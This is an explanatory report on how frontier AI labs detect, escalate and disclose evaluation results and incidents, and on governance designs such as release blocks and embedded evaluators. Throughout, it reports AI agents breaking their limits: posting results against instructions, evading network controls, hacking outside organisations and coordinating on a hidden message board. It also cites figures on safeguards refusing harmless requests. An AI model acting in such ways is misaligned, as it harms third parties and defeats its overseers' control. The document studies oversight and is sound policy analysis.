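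Another case looks more clearly like slow disclosure. On July 20, OpenAI disclosed that a long-horizon model had publicly posted benchmark results against instructions, and that it had paused the model's internal use. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. During that time, OpenAI publicly celebrated the model's mathematical ability without mentioning the problem.

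Most of Anthropic's delay may have come before it noticed the breaches. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Claude models that broke into three companies during tests were running without the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Anthropic disclosed the breaches nine days after OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement, so it may have found them by looking back through its records. But without a date for the discovery, slow disclosure remains possible. In Google's case, the two-month figure alone doesn't show how long each stage took.

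There are signs that OpenAI now reports incidents faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to a separate breach within 48 hours. It is unclear from KBC's account whether the 48 hours ran from the breach or from its discovery. OpenAI also disclosed the September 20 incident, in which a model in training got past its network controls, within about a week. Both cases came when the company was under intense public pressure, so they don't show how quickly it would act under less pressure.

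### When executives knew

According to OpenAI's technical report, teams updated executive leadership regularly during the Hugging Face response, but only after the company had identified the scope of the activity. The report doesn't give the date of the first update. The "leaders" who didn't know about the message board on July 5 were those responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, so it is also unclear whether any executive knew of the May or June warnings. In the Medicare case, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the breach with Albanese on September 23, so he knew by then and may have known weeks earlier.

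The main independent investigation doesn't settle the question either. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, which ended six days before the alert that started the company's response. OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope, and METR didn't see the company's report before publication. METR's work is good evidence of what the agents did and when, but the dates on which OpenAI noticed and understood the breach come from the company itself.

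Members of the US Congress asked OpenAI when and how it first learned of the incident, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later, Rep. Casar's office called the answer insufficient and complained that the company still hadn't released its logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. A subpoena might produce the emails needed to fill the empty column in the table.

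*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the breach. They worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could launch on time. The Times saw the messages, so the evidence is stronger than memory alone, but the excerpt gives no exact dates. The warning was about how tests were run rather than a test result. If the account is right, faster escalation would not have helped, because the executives already had the warning and chose not to act on it.

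Former staff have said more about the pressure to launch quickly than about how long findings took to reach leaders. David Robinson, who led the work on the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's releases, wrote in an essay that the company rushes from one launch to the next and can't give safety the care it needs, as quoted in Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026). His account would be consistent with hurried reports, but it doesn't show how many days passed between the end of a test and an executive reading about it.

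Three other former employees say OpenAI fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and all three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Whoever is right, staff who believe they could be fired for raising a concern will probably take longer to raise it.

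### What incidents can show about ordinary results

Noticing an ordinary evaluation result, unlike an incident, should take almost no time, because testers know when the evaluation finishes and someone is usually waiting for the score. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 55 days because nobody was looking for it. So 84 days, or even ten, would be a poor estimate of how long a routine result takes to reach leaders.

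Understanding and escalating a finding are more comparable between evaluations and incidents. Like the on-call staff on June 27, a tester with an odd score has to decide whether it matters enough to interrupt someone. A routine result may reach leaders even more slowly, since a score slightly higher than expected is less alarming than a break-in. But before a planned release, executives expect the results by a certain date, and an incident has no such date.

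The table is also a selective sample, with only a few of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has told about incidents involving its agents. Long delays and government victims attract more press coverage, which would make the typical delay look longer than it is. But the table also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, and their delays are still growing. OpenAI is reviewing agent activity back to November 2025, which Information Age reports involves around 50 petabytes of data. Any incident it finds from that month will already have gone unnoticed for most of a year.

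Most of the dates come from the companies involved, which have an interest in choosing a late starting point. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI can accurately say that it told the victim within a day of making the connection, but one of its teams had seen an important warning 55 days before that connection. A lab's own log should therefore record when anyone first saw the evidence, even if that person didn't recognise what it meant.

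### Reporting deadlines in law

The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for reporting certain incidents to public authorities. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
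|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The company discovers the incident |
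| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers the risk |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred |

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of an event, not from when it happens. If each rule had been in force and had covered both OpenAI breaches, the company would have met every non-emergency deadline in the Hugging Face case, because it disclosed its role a day after discovering it. The earlier warnings might not have started the deadlines, since the staff who saw them apparently didn't recognise a serious incident.

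If August 12 is taken as the date of awareness in the Medicare case, a report would have been due on August 15 under New York's deadline, August 17 under the EU's five-day limit and August 27 under California's 15-day limit. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10. New York's deadline, the strictest, would have shortened the 84-day delay by 26 days, but none of the three would have shortened the 55 days before August 12. The deadlines also might not have helped Services Australia directly, because the reports go to the European AI Office or to state authorities, not to the owner of the affected system.

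The laws may not cover these cases. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold as saying that the Hugging Face breach seemingly wouldn't qualify under SB 53, the RAISE Act or a similar law in Illinois. The Next Web says the German wiki case doesn't fit neatly under either security breaches or serious harm in Europe's rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that those rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI mainly blamed, which it never intended to release.

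OpenAI published its framework for reporting misbehaviour on September 16. An Australian ministerial staffer, citing news coverage, summarised two of its deadlines as six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". The cases outsiders most need to know about therefore have the least definite deadline, although OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately.

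None of the deadlines in the table would normally apply to a worrying capability evaluation, because a model that passes a dangerous hacking test inside a secure environment hasn't caused an incident. The closest requirement is in SB 53, which requires the largest developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A result that arrives the day after a summary is sent could take about three months to reach the state, which doesn't publish the summaries.

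Lawmakers could help developers discover incidents sooner by setting a deadline for reviewing test records, for example 30 days after every high-risk test. If OpenAI had met this deadline and its review had caught the Medicare breach, it would have known by July 18 at the latest. If the EU's five-day reporting limit had also applied, its report would have been due by July 23, seven weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

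## Who sees the results and who can stop a release

Delivering evaluation results quickly doesn't help if the people who receive a warning can disregard it, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did when two employees emailed them before the Hugging Face breach. A lab also needs rules on who sees a result and who can act on it.

### Whether faster information is enough

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From late March to late August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight. They typically signed off a score about a week after the interview.

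In those five months, the firm made only three changes to the version that candidates used, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. The first two changes were 95 days apart, long enough for six or seven rounds of findings. The estimated rate of critical failures, such as a dropped session, rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% around May 9. Zhang and Esposito interpret this as a problem that had been found but not yet fixed, and suggest that the firm lacked fixes more than information.

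A firm that saves up its repairs and releases them together would leave the same record, even if its engineers started work on each finding the day it arrived. The failure rate also began to fall in May, about two months before the next production change, so the July repairs can't explain the start of the recovery. The timing of code changes doesn't settle the question either. About 63% of the changes came within a week after a reviewer's sign-off, compared with 67% expected by chance, but the test would often have missed a real link.

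In the study's mathematical model, evaluation has no value if a firm's repairs are fixed in advance, however often it is done, because the results don't change what the firm does. Likewise, if a lab would launch on June 30 whatever the tests found, getting the report a week earlier has no value for that decision.

One job-interview agent is weak evidence about how frontier labs behave. But Zhang and Esposito also suggest recording which finding prompted each change when the change is made, and a lab could easily do this for releases. If no test result had changed any of ten releases, the board would have good reason to ask what the tests were for.

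### Who has the final say now

The 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The scores cover companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice, and Anthropic's are based on an older policy than the one now in force.

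The frameworks did relatively well at explaining who decides and how, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. Their weakness is that they leave decision-makers a lot of freedom. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and executives usually have final authority. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, though the board can reverse their decision.

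Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific. The three councils named in its February 2025 version no longer appear, and Stelling and colleagues found only an "appropriate governance function" in their place.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, reached similar conclusions in July. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives. The experts found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-.

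The two assessments draw on many of the same documents, and the index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings as the study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The index also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before most of the summer's incidents became public.

### The case for leaving it to executives

Labs have reasonable arguments for this discretion. Nobody yet knows which tests or safeguards work best, so a rule written a year ago may not suit a lab's current model. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be pragmatic for this reason. They also cite the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, and the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

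Executives may also know things that evaluators don't, such as whether a new safeguard is ready or whether a customer has already found a serious flaw. And if one executive makes the decision, everyone knows who is responsible for it.

These arguments support letting executives interpret a result, and certainly letting them be stricter than their advisers. They are less convincing as a reason to let executives overrule a safety objection on their own, because an executive facing a launch date and a competitor's announcement is badly placed to judge whether an inconvenient result is a false alarm.

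Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee rather than to executives. But Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to follow through on what they write.

Making the Safety Advisory Group's advice binding, as the index in effect recommends, would not remove the commercial pressure either, because the group consists of OpenAI leaders. It might be better to let executives hold back any model they liked, but require the board committee's approval before they released one against the group's advice. OpenAI's board can already reverse a decision, so this would mainly move its involvement from after the release to before it. Directors would sometimes have to meet at short notice, but if executives overruled the group often enough to make this a burden, the board would want to know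 about it anyway.

### Blocking a release until the results arrive

In most release processes, an evaluator who is still waiting for a result has to persuade someone to delay the launch. A lab can reverse this by listing the required results in advance and blocking the launch until all of them arrive. The product team then has a reason to chase late results, and nobody has to decide to delay the launch.

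In December 2024, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting safety work short to stay competitive, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*.

OpenAI used a block of this kind after the Hugging Face breach. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is evidence that a large lab can enforce a default block when it wants to, but not that it would do so for a late biology test with no breach in the news.

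If a missing result blocks a launch, one broken test could delay it for weeks. The lab could allow exceptions, as long as each one has a named approver from outside the product team, a written reason and an expiry date. Staff may also try to shorten the list of required tests to keep their launch from being blocked, so changes to the list should apply only to models that haven't started testing.

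The wording of the rule also matters, because a rule that says a release "may" be blocked doesn't require the company to block it. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments, according to Stelling and colleagues.

The law gives labs only a small incentive to keep such a rule. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $40 billion in August, so the maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of its revenue. Fines might even encourage a company's lawyers to prefer the word "may" in its framework. In practice, the board would have to enforce the block.

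### A named person with the power to stop

A default block applies only while results are missing. If all the results are in and one of them is worrying, someone needs the authority to stop the release, and everyone else needs to know who that is.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest example of an executive risk officer. No other company scored above 25% for having one. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell, though, whether the officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them. Banks and other high-risk businesses usually separate these jobs, because a person who helped plan a launch will find it harder to object to it. The published wording also doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

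G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, instead uses a committee made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. A committee is harder to pressure than one person but takes longer to assemble.

Giving many people a veto would stop too many launches by mistake. If any of five people could stop a launch, and each independently did so wrongly 5% of the time, they would wrongly stop about 23% of launches. A more practical arrangement would let several people impose a short hold, perhaps 48 hours, and give one person the power to extend it. A wrong decision by one of the five would then usually delay the launch by two days.

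A lab should also give the person who can stop a release every earlier warning about the model, including those that someone has closed. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message board, so authority alone would not have helped them much.

An officer's power to stop a release may also be ineffective in practice, because the chief executive may be able to replace anyone who uses it. To guard against this, the board could require that only it can remove the officer or cut their pay. NVIDIA's framework commits the company to regular safety drills, and it would help if labs similarly practised halting a launch, including the calls to customers and the marketing team. If nobody has ever used the power, outsiders will struggle to tell whether no release needed stopping or people were afraid to stop one.

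### Deadlines for reviewers

A fixed deadline prevents a report from waiting indefinitely for comments, and the time outside reviews take shows why a lab might want one. METR published its review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on May 8. It published reviews of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5. Counting from the end of the month in each report's title, the three reviews took at least 69, 50 and 66 days.

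METR may well have sent Anthropic its comments before publishing them. But the November review assessed the risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15, so it was 113 days out of date when the public saw it. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

Deadlines can also make decisions worse, and the best evidence comes from drug regulation. Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish its reviews by set dates. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

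That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because regulators withdraw few drugs. FDA staff disputed some of the data in a letter to the same journal and found no significant difference in their own analysis. Carpenter's team defended its conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 study by Carpenter and other co-authors, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines may cut short the last stage of deliberation.

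A separate team led by Nicholas Downing reported a smaller effect in 2017. Among 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved close to a deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs the agency reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than average, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

Difficult cases could explain part of the pattern. A drug with an unclear safety record takes longer to review, so the agency is more likely to decide just before the deadline, and the drug might have caused problems no matter when the agency approved it. The studies can't fully rule this out, since nobody assigns deadlines at random. Still, more than one analysis has found the pattern, so it's reasonable to treat a decision made just before a deadline as more likely to be wrong, whatever the reason.

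The pressure is probably greater at AI labs than at the FDA. A lab's internal reviewers, unlike the FDA's, work for the company that wants to launch the product, and the launch date may be public before their review begins.

This suggests that a missed review deadline should never count as approval. If reviewers have ten days and haven't finished on the tenth, the decision should go to the person who can stop the release, and the release should stay blocked. The lab can also record how many approvals come in the last two days before a launch. If most do, it should start by retesting a few of those models.

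### Where evaluators report

All these rules depend on evaluators being willing to report bad news. An evaluator whose bonus depends on a product manager has a reason to describe a worrying score as borderline, and executives may never learn that the evaluator was worried. Having evaluators answer to someone outside the product line reduces that pressure.

In a July 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI put its safety department under Glaese, who is also responsible for research, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

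The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, but OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The report and the denial could both be partly right if the evaluators kept their jobs while the team's structure changed.

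Chen's argument has some force because evaluators who work beside researchers will hear about a new checkpoint sooner and understand it better, so they can start tests earlier. An isolated team might be the last to learn that training had changed. The case for separation rests mostly on other industries, where Stelling and colleagues explain that separation helps prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety. No study seems to compare the two arrangements at AI labs.

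A lab can get most of both advantages if evaluators work with the research team every day but someone outside that team controls their pay, promotion and dismissal. Evaluators also need a way to report to someone above their manager. Amazon's framework includes a version of this: when a result exceeds a critical threshold, the testing team's report goes to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, so two of the three recipients are outside the model team.

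### Raw results alongside the summary

In the earlier testing-log example, executives would have had 12 more days to prepare for a delay if they had received the scores and test records as soon as the test finished. They could also have used those records to check later whether the summary left out a caveat.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to routinely give its board evaluation results before deciding on a release. OpenAI's board committee can demand reports when it needs them, and Anthropic's board normally hears of a decision after the executives have made it.

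In the interview-agent study, a second, much stricter reviewer joined the first on May 21. The raw average then stayed almost flat. But when the researchers adjusted for who had scored each interview, they found that the agent was improving by about a tenth of a standard deviation a month. A board that saw only the raw scores would have concluded that the repairs weren't working.

But the same study shows that a report based on a combined score can miss a large drop in quality. In the early summer, one reviewer's overall rating of a test version of the agent fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the combined checklist score barely moved because the checklist had no item for whatever was wrong.

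The board should therefore get both the raw results and the summary. The raw results should go out at once with a short note from the testers on known faults, and the summary should follow when it's ready. Few directors will read thousands of test records, but a director could read ten chosen at random, or ask someone independent to do so. Biology results need more care, because every extra copy of a dangerous protocol is another chance for a leak. For those, the board could receive the scores and view the rest in a secure room.

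### Recorded dissent and internal audit

The decision report described earlier has a row for dissent. That row does little good if executives can read it and go ahead without responding, so the person who approves the release should have to answer any dissent in writing first. If the answer doesn't satisfy the dissenter, the dissent and the answer should both go to the board.

Anthropic scored 90% on whistleblower protections. Its staff can report a breach of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about the officer can go to the board. But these channels are for breaches, and an evaluator who thinks a close result should have had another week of testing isn't reporting one. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but includes no promise that staff won't suffer retaliation. Three employees have said OpenAI fired them for raising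 concerns, so such a promise would probably matter more than another reporting form.

A company's lawyers may object to recording dissent because the record can end up in court. The risk is real for OpenAI because California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. But staff will write down their worries anyway, as the two employees who emailed the executives did. A formal record would at least include the company's reasons for going ahead, which an unanswered email lacks.

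Internal audit checks whether the lab followed its own process. An auditor who had no part in the tests could compare the dates of each report and decision, look for expired exceptions, and check whether a few caveats in the tester's notes reached the chief executive's copy. Seven of the 12 companies in the framework study, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%. In its older policy, Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, which would cover whether the company had followed its procedures but not whether its judgments about risk were right.

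An audit comes too late to affect the release it examines, but it is useful for finding delays that recur with every release. Anthropic's own review in 2024 found a late round of tests and missing elicitation techniques, so a lab can find faults worth fixing even when it examines itself. An auditor who reported to the board would have less reason to be lenient with the people involved.

### Embedded evaluators

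Outside evaluators have traditionally seen what a lab chose to show them and needed its permission to publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. In the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, no lab promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An embedded evaluator could see results on the same day as staff, instead of waiting for the lab's summary.

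Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, and said Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Accenture would therefore not meet a condition that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

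The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on October 15, goes further. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions that it can dispute publicly. Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

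OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Most of the details in the table come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length. The details on Anthropic come from NDTV.

| Lab and evaluator | Size or length | What the evaluator examines | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions |
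| Anthropic, SecureBio | Not given | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI, METR | Not given | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given |
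| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on models that only staff use |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not given | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to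 confirm something.

These conditions matter especially for delays. The people who know that a report sat unread for a week are probably junior staff, and they would discuss it on Slack. An evaluator who sees only checkpoints and test scores would never find out. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The plan for Transluce gives some reason for optimism, because a second assessment in early 2027 should include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. That would be the first outside look at this step under OpenAI's programme.

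There is good evidence that an outside evaluator will contradict a lab in public. In May, METR (2026) raised several objections to Anthropic's case on automated R&D, including the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. But METR was reviewing a finished report, and there is no public sign that its review changed a release.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He sells security services and has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the team's small size supports his argument. The team could still do a narrow job well, such as checking every release decision against the results that existed that day.

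Security is another concern, because hackers can target every outsider who has access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having outsiders work on Anthropic's laptops should reduce this risk, because less material has to leave the company.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have more power behind them, because their regulator can order a bank to change its practices. The published terms for METR cover access and publication but don't mention any power to stop a release. Labs could make the arrangement more like bank supervision by asking the embedded evaluator, before each major release, for a short statement of which required results it has seen and whether it agrees with the summary.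 The board should receive that statement directly.

### Matching the design to the problem

A lab that can't adopt all of these designs at once should probably start with the default block and the power to stop a release, because the other designs improve information that executives could still ignore. It can then choose among the rest based on where its log shows delays.

| Design | Delay or misreading it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
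|---|---|---|
| Evaluators report outside the product line | A team softens a worrying result before passing it on | Evaluators may hear about new checkpoints later |
| Raw results go to executives and the board with the summary | Leaders wait for the report, or a caveat disappears on the way | Unadjusted scores can mislead |
| Fixed deadline for review | A finished report waits for comments | Reviewers may rush a difficult case |
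| Release blocked by default | A launch goes ahead before a late result arrives | Staff may shorten the list of required tests |
| Named person with power to stop | Staff lose time finding someone with authority | The person may lack the history or fear for their job |
| Recorded dissent | A close or disputed result reaches leaders as a settled one | Executives can answer the objection and proceed anyway |
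| Internal audit | The same delay happens at every release and nobody notices | It comes too late for the release under review |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders see results late, or only in the lab's own summary | They can't stop a release, and the lab sets their access |

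## Deciding while results are incomplete

A lab that blocks releases until every required result arrives will still face requests for exceptions. An outside evaluator's software may break in the last week, or a high quick score may call for a slow test that nobody had planned. Whoever can approve the exception has five options:

- wait for the missing result
- release the model to a few customers
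- release it with the dangerous ability reduced
- release it with the safeguards it would need if the result were bad
- release it as planned and withdraw it if the result is bad

A lab can combine several of these. A limited release reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but releasing it to a dozen vetted security firms won't show how well the safeguards hold up against strangers. A lab can reduce an ability by leaving out a tool, such as the program that runs code, or by blocking certain requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's default version completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that a security flaw is real. Astra completed 92% for vetted users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work. The default version still has the ability, so anyone who gets past the blocks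 can use it.

### Provisional classification

Anthropic and OpenAI now commonly apply the stronger safeguards immediately. They usually do this after provisionally classifying a model as having crossed a threshold because tests have not yet ruled that out.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its usual safeguards trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected the models' weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was a stronger set, designed to resist sophisticated attackers other than governments. Anthropic called this "a precautionary and provisional action" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold for ASL-3. A reader quoted this wording in a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post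 on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The decision was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic therefore had to use the stronger safeguards until it could show that Opus 4 didn't need them.

Anthropic could apply its AI Safety Level 3 standard without delaying the launch of a later model because it had prepared early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to implement the standard when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require it, because later models might. A lab that starts building safeguards only when a result is late will still have to wait for them to be ready before it can launch.

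OpenAI first used the approach for biology. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Later that year, OpenAI began planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

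OpenAI applies the same reasoning to individual test questions. Astra refused many of the biology questions in its capability tests, so testers couldn't tell whether it could have answered them correctly. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper estimate. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% warning level. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests for the High threshold, but it would have done so on only two if OpenAI had counted refusals as failures.

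### What provisional classification costs

The safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary, and in the meantime they block some harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's biology safeguards for OpenAI. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If a laboratory trial later showed that a model gave novices no real help, its developer would have turned away harmless requests unnecessarily.

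Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly pause or stop long-running tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. For customers who build their own software on Astra, the task stops, and they can't review the flagged action and continue. OpenAI estimated that its new internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

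A provisional classification also reduces the pressure to finish the test, because the launch no longer depends on it. More than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still called the High rating for biology precautionary in Astra's system card, and said that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Two of the three tests with scores above their warning levels may also have become too easy to distinguish between models. The continued use of a precautionary rating doesn't prove that OpenAI put off the studies, since they take months and each new model raises the question again. But a lab could use a provisional classification indefinitely without learning whether it was right.

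To prevent this, a lab could set a deadline for the missing test when it classifies the model. If it misses the deadline, it should keep the safeguards in place, because removing them would reward the lab for being late. It should also hold back any more capable model until the test is done.

The lab also needs to specify whether a provisional classification triggers every duty attached to the threshold. The commenter on Opus 4 asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one treated as if it had, and whether the difference meant Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise. The simplest rule is to treat a provisional classification as crossing the threshold for every purpose until the lab withdraws it in writing.

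### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first gave Astra a provisional classification and stronger safeguards. It then released the model broadly but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected users.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Enough evidence to decide either way |
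| August 28 | OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run under new safety requirements | A published final rating |
| September 1 | OpenAI rated Astra Critical | Some outside tests of Astra's behaviour |
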